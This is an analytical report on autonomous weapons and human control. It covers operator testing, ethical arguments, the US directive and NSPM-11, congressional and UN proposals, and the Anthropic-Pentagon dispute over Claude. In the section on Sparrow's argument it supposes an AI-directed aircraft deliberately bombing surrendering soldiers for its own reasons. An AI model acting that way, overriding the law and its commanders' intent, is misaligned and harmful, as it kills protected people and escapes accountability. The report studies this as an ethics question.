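Testers should report every late stop, because an average can hide delays. If operators have 10 seconds to stop an attack, and nine stops take 5 seconds but one takes 25, the average is within the limit at 7 seconds, but one strike still goes ahead.

With 300 planted errors for each interface, the trial could reveal a large difference between the two designs. It couldn't rank individual operators, because at three planted errors a shift, each would need 34 shifts to reach 100. The trial should also include some shifts without software advice, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the advice helped. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compares the US Military Academy with the general public, creates this kind of baseline by telling some participants that their team can't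 reach them.

A high rate of corrections doesn't prove good supervision, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so reviewers also have to read individual cases. A rate of zero is more informative, because an operator who never overrules software known to make mistakes isn't checking its output.

Planting errors in live weapon operations would be dangerous because a software fault could cause a real strike on a false target. An operator might also dismiss a real warning as another test. Armed forces should limit these tests to simulators and exercises with unarmed drones.

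### Control across a weapon's life

Before an operator sits down at the station, other people have made many of the choices that determine what they can do. The AutoPractices Project therefore recommends practices for nine stages of a military AI system's life. It drew them from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. The table lists a selection of these practices and combines the two stages of use.

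| Stage | Examples of what people should do |
|---|---|
| Before development | Set the system's purpose and limits, and decide where people must be able to intervene |
| Research and development | Record gaps in the training data; involve users in designing the interface |
| Purchase | Make sure the supplier's priorities don't displace the original aims |
| Testing | Test the interface with users; bring in independent auditors |
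| Training | Practise cross-checking the software and handling its failures |
| Political and strategic decisions | Consider escalation and how an enemy may respond |
| Command and tactical use | Slow the tempo, have several operators review a target, and keep logs |
| Review | Compare results with the original limits; retest after updates |

This approach's main strength is that it gives tasks to people who have time to do them. An operator can't redesign an interface in the middle of an attack, but a buyer can reject one that hides the age of its data. However, the toolkit collects expert advice and doesn't test whether the practices reduce mistakes. Some practices are also hard to follow. The project acknowledges that armed forces that buy a finished product may have had no chance to involve their operators in its design.

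Experts also don't fully agree on the goal, meaningful human control. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed twelve specialists from fields including engineering, philosophy and the military, and found both consensus and variation in what they meant by the term. A designer, a buyer and a commander could each follow the toolkit while working towards different standards.

Spreading control over many people can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition suggests fixing this by naming one person at each handover who has to understand both what the system can't do and what the next user expects of it.

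That person also needs the power to refuse an update. If a supplier changes the recognition software or moves the stop button, the station's trial results no longer apply, so the unit should repeat the trial before using the new version with live weapons.

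## If machines perform better, should people still decide?

Keeping a person in command takes time and staff, and sometimes makes a force miss the chance to fire. If a machine attacked fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced, insisting on a human decision could also lead to more civilian deaths. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross separates objections based on the technology's limits, which better performance could answer, from ethical objections that would remain however capable the technology became.

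### The case for replacement

The best-known case for replacement comes from a roboticist, Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). It has four steps:

1. Soldiers attack the wrong people, and sometimes commit crimes, out of fear, anger and exhaustion.
2. Machines have no such feelings.
3. A machine that obeyed the law of war more reliably than soldiers do would spare civilians.
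4. Armies might therefore have a duty to use it.

Arkin doesn't expect the machine to be perfect, only better than people.

The main evidence for the first step is a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the U.S. Army Surgeon General's Office. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to say so. Fewer than half of all respondents said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. However, the survey didn't measure unlawful killing, and heavy fighting may have caused both the anger and the mistreatment.

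Arkin's list of reasons why armed groups kill civilians also includes punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. Leaders can order such killings calmly. A soldier might refuse the order, but a machine would carry it out unless someone had designed it to refuse. Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may not want robots that can refuse orders.

Arkin's best example for the second step is self-preservation. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't slow down. A robot can wait for better evidence, and if the car turns out to hold a bomb, the army loses a robot instead of a soldier. But a remotely operated robot has the same advantage, because its operator isn't in danger either. This is a good reason to move people away from the checkpoint, but it doesn't show that they should stop making the decision. Arkin could reply that remote crews make mistakes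 too, and he cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

Arkin also thinks a machine could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes. That is plausible, but Patriot software mistook a British Tornado for a missile, so misidentification doesn't require fear or stress. Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that killing without emotion isn't necessarily more humane. In their view, restraint weakens when authorities approve killing, when it becomes routine and when the killers stop seeing their targets as people, and autonomous weapons make all three worse. This is a reason to doubt that removing emotion makes killing more restrained, but it doesn't show that machines would pick the wrong target more often.

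### What nobody has measured

The third step is the weakest, because no public data compare machines with soldiers in combat. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin says his laboratory tested its prototype only in simulation and describes the work as "baby-steps". The unsolved problems he lists include telling fighters from civilians and recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, observe in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) that scientists had mostly offered best estimates or assertions on this point. They cite Arkin as an optimist and the roboticist Noel Sharkey as a pessimist.

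A fair comparison would give soldiers and machines similar missions among similar numbers of civilians, and have an independent investigator establish whom each had killed. But this would measure only the error rate. If a machine halved the civilian deaths per attack but the army using it attacked three times as often because no soldiers were at risk, civilian deaths would rise by half. Leaders might also go to war more readily, an objection that Simpson and Müller call serious.

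Arkin also compares the machine with an unaided soldier, but software good enough to fire alone could instead check a soldier's decision. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with civilians, a soldier would wrongly shoot ten times and a machine five times. If the gun fired only when both agreed, and their mistakes were unrelated, there would be one wrongful shot in 20,000 encounters. Real mistakes overlap, because both may mistake a pipe for a weapon, and a soldier may defer to the machine. Requiring agreement also takes time and blocks some lawful shots. Still, where there is time for both to judge, the soldier is unnecessary only if the machine alone outperforms the two together. The philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that researchers should work on improving the ethical performance of human decision-makers.

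Arkin qualifies the fourth step. He says there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use a machine that outperforms soldiers, and compares this with Human Rights Watch's position that attackers in cities should use precision-guided weapons. But he also supports a moratorium on such machines until they meet international standards, and wants them used only in narrow situations alongside soldiers.

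A lower death toll may not be enough to create a duty, because who bears the remaining risk also matters. Simpson and Müller borrow the philosopher James Lenman's example of a government that can choose between two policies to protect 20 million people.

| | Risk to 19 million people | Risk to the other million | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
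| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Unequal change | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 100,000 | 11 |

The unequal policy saves the most lives, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller think this is wrong, because precautions should aim at the safety of each person they affect. They therefore require an autonomous weapon to expose the other side's civilians to less risk of wrongful death than an all-human force would, and to keep that risk as low as technically feasible. By the same reasoning, a weapon that halved civilian deaths overall could still be unacceptable if it made shepherds more likely to die because their staffs look like rifles.

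### Who answers for the machine's crime?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argues that armies shouldn't use highly autonomous weapons even if they work well. He imagines an aircraft under the direction of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It recognises that they are surrendering and has its reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three possible defendants:

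- *The programmers.* They may have warned the buyer about the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices they couldn't predict or control.
- *The commander.* If the machine really chose the target, punishing the commander means punishing someone for a decision they didn't control.
- *The machine.* Punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. If a machine could suffer as a person does, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

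Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the killing, which leaves a responsibility gap. He thinks a just war requires someone to be accountable, because an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than people often suppose. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled artillery, where the officer who orders the fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The responsibility gap he describes arises as machines begin to choose in a fuller sense, with goals and beliefs they can revise. A weapon can meet the American definition of autonomy while falling far short of this kind of choice.

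Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller reply with the example of Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in and around Uganda. They have no doubt that Kony and his senior officers are responsible for the killings those children carried out. An adult who gives a child a gun is still to blame even if the child made some of the decisions. This argument is convincing for a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it is likely to kill unlawfully, but it doesn't settle whether a careful commander is to blame when a well-tested weapon does something nobody expected.

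The legal doctrine of command responsibility helps with part of that case. It makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine doesn't fit machines well, because a machine can't commit a crime, and Asaro warns that autonomous weapons could therefore shield commanders from liability. But its main idea still applies. A commander who learns that a machine bombed a surrendering column, and sends it out again unchanged, is to blame for what it does next.

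Monday's bombing is a harder case because, as Devitt notes, people aren't morally responsible for what they could not have foreseen. Simpson and Müller reply by separating responsibility from blame. Suppose regulators approve a malaria drug because it prevents many deaths and causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. The company isn't to blame when a patient hallucinates, but it is responsible and may owe compensation because it knowingly sold a product with that risk.

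For weapons, regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would build weapons that met it, and commanders would use them only in the conditions they were designed for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part and a weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame, but the state that accepted the risk could explain its decision and compensate the family.

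This answers much of Sparrow's argument, because the relatives would learn who accepted the risk and why, although no one would go to prison. It works less well for weapons than for medicines, because regulators normally protect patients in their own country. A government at war would decide how often its weapon may kill another country's civilians, who have no vote there, and would have an interest in a lenient standard. Simpson and Müller want international bodies to hold states to account, but it is unclear how inspectors would do this during a war.

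### Does death by algorithm violate dignity?

Asaro argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that it is legally and morally justified "in each and every case". On this view, a machine that made no mistakes would still wrong the people it killed. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey surveys several versions of the argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says a machine can't understand the value of the life it takes. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns says the machine reduces its target to an object to destroy, and the target has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. Heyns also thinks it harms the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

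An obvious objection to Asaro is that a shell or a mine doesn't deliberate either. An artillery crew may fire at map coordinates without seeing anyone, and the people under the shells can't appeal to the crew. Asaro could answer that an officer still decided to shell that place at that moment. But somebody also decides to send out an autonomous weapon, so the difference is how closely the human decision is tied to the particular person who dies.

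Mines are a less helpful comparison for defenders of autonomous weapons, because resembling a mine is hardly a point in a weapon's favour. Sparrow argues that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty that bans them, but they had other strong reasons to do so, above all that mines kill civilians long after a war ends. The treaty therefore doesn't prove that they accepted the dignity argument.

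Simpson and Müller expect the horror of robot killing to fade, as it did with artillery. They also argue that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. In some cultures, for example, a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury. This may be right about insults, but it doesn't answer Asaro. If the wrong is that nobody considered whether this person should die, it is still wrong once people are used to it.

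The dignity argument is much weaker when it has to outweigh lives. If machines were half as likely as humans to wrongfully kill a town's residents, few residents would probably accept the higher risk just to have a human make the decision. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, so campaigners shouldn't rely on dignity alone. Sparrow has since moved partway towards the defenders. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argues that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, while also defending the intuition that something about it is wrong.

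### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make an argument that applies even if autonomous weapons follow the law of war better than people do. They point out that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but doesn't oblige them to. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would use that permission every time.

Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this story and similar ones, in which soldiers declined to kill an enemy who was bathing or smoking.

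According to Shany and Shereshevsky, human restraint in using force has value beyond the lives it saves. As long as a person might decide not to shoot, both the attacker and the target can believe that the outcome isn't fixed. Shany and Shereshevsky think this possibility is part of human dignity, even if someone is spared only on a whim.

Both the legal premise and the concern about lives are sound. Suppose that in one campaign, soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians and spare 20 enemy fighters whom they could lawfully have shot. A machine that killed five civilians and spared no fighters would save five civilians, but 20 more fighters would die. Someone who counts only breaches of the law would call this an improvement. Nobody knows the real numbers. Arkin cites an American study from the Second World War in which only 15% of about 400 men had fired at the enemy during an engagement,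 though 80% had the chance. Historians have questioned those figures, and soldiers may hold their fire out of fear as well as mercy.

The claim about open possibility is less convincing. Discretion allows cruelty as well as mercy, and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed compassion must also count those who deliberately killed civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by valuing choice itself, whatever the motive. But it is hard to see why a targeted man should take comfort in the chance that a soldier will spare him on a whim if the same freedom allows the soldier to kill out of vengeance. Soldiers are also less free than the argument suggests, because they can be punished for refusing a lawful order to fire.

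Commanders could also build some restraint into a machine by forbidding it to attack anyone who is retreating, asleep or unarmed, even where the law would allow it. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine which imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They would still object that its mercy was scripted, but a sleeping soldier would be spared either way. The stronger objection is that people writing rules in advance would miss some of the reasons a soldier might hold fire, such as seeing an enemy hold up his trousers as he runs.

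The argument applies mainly to weapons that target people. When a gun fires at a missile, there is no one aboard whose life could be spared, unless the target is really a crewed aircraft mistaken for a missile. The argument also counts against artillery fire at people the crew can't see, so it supports a general preference for weapons whose users can see their targets and hold fire.

### The operator who takes the blame

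Sparrow warned that requiring a person to approve each attack may not be enough, though it might seem to satisfy him, Asaro, and Shany and Shereshevsky. If a pilot fires because an AI system wrongly labelled an aircraft hostile, it is unclear how much of the blame the pilot deserves.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, in practice, people often blame the nearest human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the people behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

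Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also put off fixing a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. Early newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

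Elish also discusses the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and given the operator almost no warning, but prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This is a mixed example, since an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. People in a crumple zone can be partly responsible and still take far more than their share of the blame.

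The risk of creating a moral crumple zone is an argument against token supervision as much as against autonomy. If an officer has two seconds to approve a strike, investigators can blame the officer and may overlook the people who set the software's threshold and the pace of attacks. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) objects that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify how much the person must contribute and encourages policymakers to "slap a human in". Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and software that only advises a person, but that difference is small if the person has no time to reject the advice.

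Commanders can end up in a crumple zone too. If an army answers Sparrow by having a colonel sign for whatever the machine does, but the colonel could not understand it or refuse to use it, the army has only shifted the unfair blame to a higher rank. The tracing condition helps because it requires someone who understood both the machine and their own responsibility. Investigators also need to ask who could have changed the outcome, which will often be a buyer, a tester or a general.

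### Half the deaths

Suppose soldiers fighting a campaign would wrongly kill 100 civilians. A machine could achieve the same military result and wrongly kill 50, but nobody could have foreseen any of its errors. The table shows how the main arguments apply to this case.

| | Use the machine? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Arkin | Yes, perhaps as a duty | Fifty fewer civilians die |
| Simpson and Müller | Yes, if it meets their two conditions on risk | Civilians are safer, and nobody is to blame for errors that no reasonable precaution would prevent |
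| Sparrow (2007) | No, if it truly chooses its own targets | Nobody can fairly answer for the 50 deaths |
| Asaro | No | A person must judge each use of lethal force |
| Shany and Shereshevsky | Unclear | A dramatic improvement could outweigh the value of restraint, but they don't say how large it must be |

Sparrow's position would mean 50 more deaths here so that somebody can answer for each one. Even a human force wouldn't always provide that accountability. The United States disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air 655, and many wartime errors are accidents for which no one is to blame. Sparrow allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, but that distinction would matter little to the 50 people who could have lived.

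If tests show that the machine will wrongly kill about 50 people, the claim that nobody could have foreseen the deaths is only partly true. Its commanders can foresee the number, though not who will die or why. They can answer for accepting that number, as a drug company can for its drug's side effects. Refusing to use the machine is then hard to defend, unless a person working with it would do even better or it would kill many enemy fighters whom soldiers would have spared.

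But if nobody can foresee the errors, it is also hard to know that there will be only 50. Soldiers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas a thousand machines with the same software can all make the same mistake at once. A machine that wrongly killed nobody in nine campaigns and 500 people in the tenth would also average 50 per campaign, but it would look perfect after the first nine. Its commanders would need to be able to stop every copy at once, and to find the cause before sending any of them out again, because otherwise they would have no way of knowing whether the machines would repeat the mistake.

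## What do governments, armed forces and AI companies require?

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the main American rules on testing, limiting and stopping autonomous weapons, as well as the American definitions. It requires human judgement and realistic tests, and some weapons also need approval from senior officials. It does not generally require a person to approve each strike.

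### Human judgement under the American directive

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". An operator could exercise judgement by checking a target just before the shot, or a commander could do so hours earlier by choosing where a weapon may search and for how long. The American phrase is therefore closer to meaningful human command than to Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks.

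Other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. If Scharre's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers readied in 2003 needed that information.

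The directive requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to test it again after software changes. But it sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so officials have to decide what level is acceptable for each weapon.

Autonomous weapons outside four exempt groups also need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, tests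 must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No |
| Supervised autonomous gun that defends a base or crewed ship against incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends deployed drones against other machines | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy equipment | No |
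| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people by itself | Yes |
| Drone that searches for vehicles and attacks them by itself | Yes |

The exempt weapons must still meet the rules on judgement and testing. Both defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at equipment, so a sentry gun that shoots intruders by itself needs the review even if a soldier can veto its shots. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones.

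The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the separate requirements for testing and human judgement.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). An unnamed defence official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That claim is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is defensible only if "in the loop" includes the person who switches the weapon on.

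The Pentagon's directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's principles for responsible AI. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon weapons and other projects using AI don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

### The update due in September

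On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The latest public version found is the January 2023 text, so it is unknown whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing it.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this definition could be stricter than the 2023 directive for a drone out of radio contact, because nobody could monitor or correct the drone during an attack. But the memorandum also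 tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and it doesn't mention approval of individual strikes.

A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hasty revision. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but thought it could be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

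### What Congress may add

The defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can change a statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, that would make much of the directive law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists what the draft would require of autonomous weapons:

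- Operators can supervise the weapon, and can intervene or end its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control.
- The people in control receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system keeps records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without spelling out what that judgement would look like, as NOTUS points out. However, its list of requirements is more demanding than the phrase. A drone designed to work without a radio link would have difficulty meeting the requirements for supervision and manual control, unless the Pentagon interpreted them as applying only before launch.

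The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could supply some of the evidence missing for air defence, where near misses rarely become public. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work as expected, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it wasn't trying to stop autonomous weapons.

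Both chambers' versions also dealt with planning software, which the directive largely leaves out. The Senate draft would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate levels of judgement, NOTUS reports. The House committee's version was less specific overall and left more to the Pentagon. It would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software such as Maven, even when an officer orders every strike.

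On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the committee's bill and the version the House had passed in July. Both chambers still had to vote on it. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. The committee's announcement doesn't mention the human-judgement provisions, so they can't yet be treated as more than proposals.

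### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Here "command" means a headquarters under a four-star officer, which would bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

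A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary of the Senate bill that the bill would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers as necessary, according to the memo.

None of the published plans changes who may authorise a strike. In the Senate version, the new headquarters would train forces and develop doctrine, and other commands would use the weapons in operations. The doctrine could still have a large effect, because it can determine in practice how much judgement counts as "appropriate".

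### What the UN draft would require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

The chair of the talks has circulated a draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The wording is a compromise, because the United States prefers "judgment" while many other states and campaigners want "control". "Context-appropriate" allows the requirement to vary with the target and the surroundings, so a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea might need less supervision than a drone over a town.

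The draft follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest by limiting, for example, target types, operating time and area. Governments disagree less about this structure than about which weapons to ban and whether the rules should be binding.

The *United States* regards existing law as the basis for any rules. In 2023 draft articles written with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it proposed to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and to set out measures for using the others lawfully. The prohibition would mainly confirm an existing one, since the law of war already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States argued that the main issue is whether a machine carries out the intentions of its commander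 and operators. On that view, more direct control isn't always better, because a guided missile may hit the intended target more reliably than a shell aimed by a person.

Russia also says existing law is sufficient and opposes a binding treaty. In its contribution to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, it accepted that people should have control but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. Such a rule would give other governments very little to inspect or enforce.

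*China* supports banning a narrow group of autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five to fall under the ban, adding a working off switch would make it acceptable. China has said it would support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe.

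A much larger group of *states seeking a treaty* includes Austria, Mexico, Costa Rica and the Philippines. In the 2023 Belén Communiqué, Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, built around meaningful human control. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution supporting a move towards negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against.

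The *International Committee of the Red Cross* (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, set out a detailed proposal in *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021). It wants binding rules that prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For the rest, it wants a combination of limits:

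- The targets would be objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.
- Time, area and scale would be small enough for a person to exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.
- Armed forces would use the weapons only in situations such as those where no civilians are present.
- People would be able to supervise the weapon effectively, and to intervene and deactivate it in time.

The Red Cross therefore doesn't require a person to press a button before every shot, but its limits would rule out many weapons that American policy allows.

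The convention's members took up the draft at their review conference in November 2026. On 21 November they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but the members didn't decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The decision doesn't yet require any state to change a weapon.

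### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can also set limits through the contracts under which armed forces use their models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

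Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that proper safeguards didn't exist. But he supported partly autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical for national defence. His objection depends on the technology's present limits, unlike Asaro's claim that a machine must never make the decision.

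Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

By their own accounts, neither side wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon at that time. They disagreed about who should make the decision if the Pentagon later changed its mind. The Pentagon's strongest argument is that elected leaders and military commanders, not suppliers, answer for the use of force. A commander also can't rely on software that a company might withdraw during an operation. Anthropic's strongest arguments are that the developer may know better than the customer where a model fails, and that "any lawful use" is a weak limit when no law specifically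 restricts autonomous weapons.

A contract can forbid a use of software without giving the supplier the power to switch it off during a mission. NSPM-11 deals with both contract restrictions and the power to switch software off. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people regard the termination rule as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

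On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, with a phase-out period, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Klare says this essentially barred the company from federal contracts. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The dispute was still in federal court in September, according to Klare, who thought the two sides might yet settle it. Many agencies were still using Claude in some form.

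### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within a day of Hegseth's decision and published part of the wording. Axios reported that month that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard. The Information reported in April that Google had also signed.

| Company | Term on autonomous weapons | Who decides on a lawful use? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (the Pentagon refused) | No use in fully autonomous weapons | The contract forbids it |
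| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | The government, within technical limits that OpenAI sets |
| Google (as reported) | Not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | The government; Google has no veto |
| xAI (as reported) | Any lawful use | The government |

The clause in OpenAI's terms depends on what the government already requires, though OpenAI presented the terms as a firm limit. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, the clause might not prevent OpenAI's model from directing a drone that had passed the senior review. The published wording cites the January 2023 version of the directive, and OpenAI argued that this would keep the present standards in force even if the government later relaxed them.

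OpenAI's technical limit may matter more. The company said its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and that it would keep control of its safety software. A drone out of radio contact couldn't use such a model. But the limit does less to prevent a cloud model used at a headquarters from choosing targets and sending their coordinates to connected drones.

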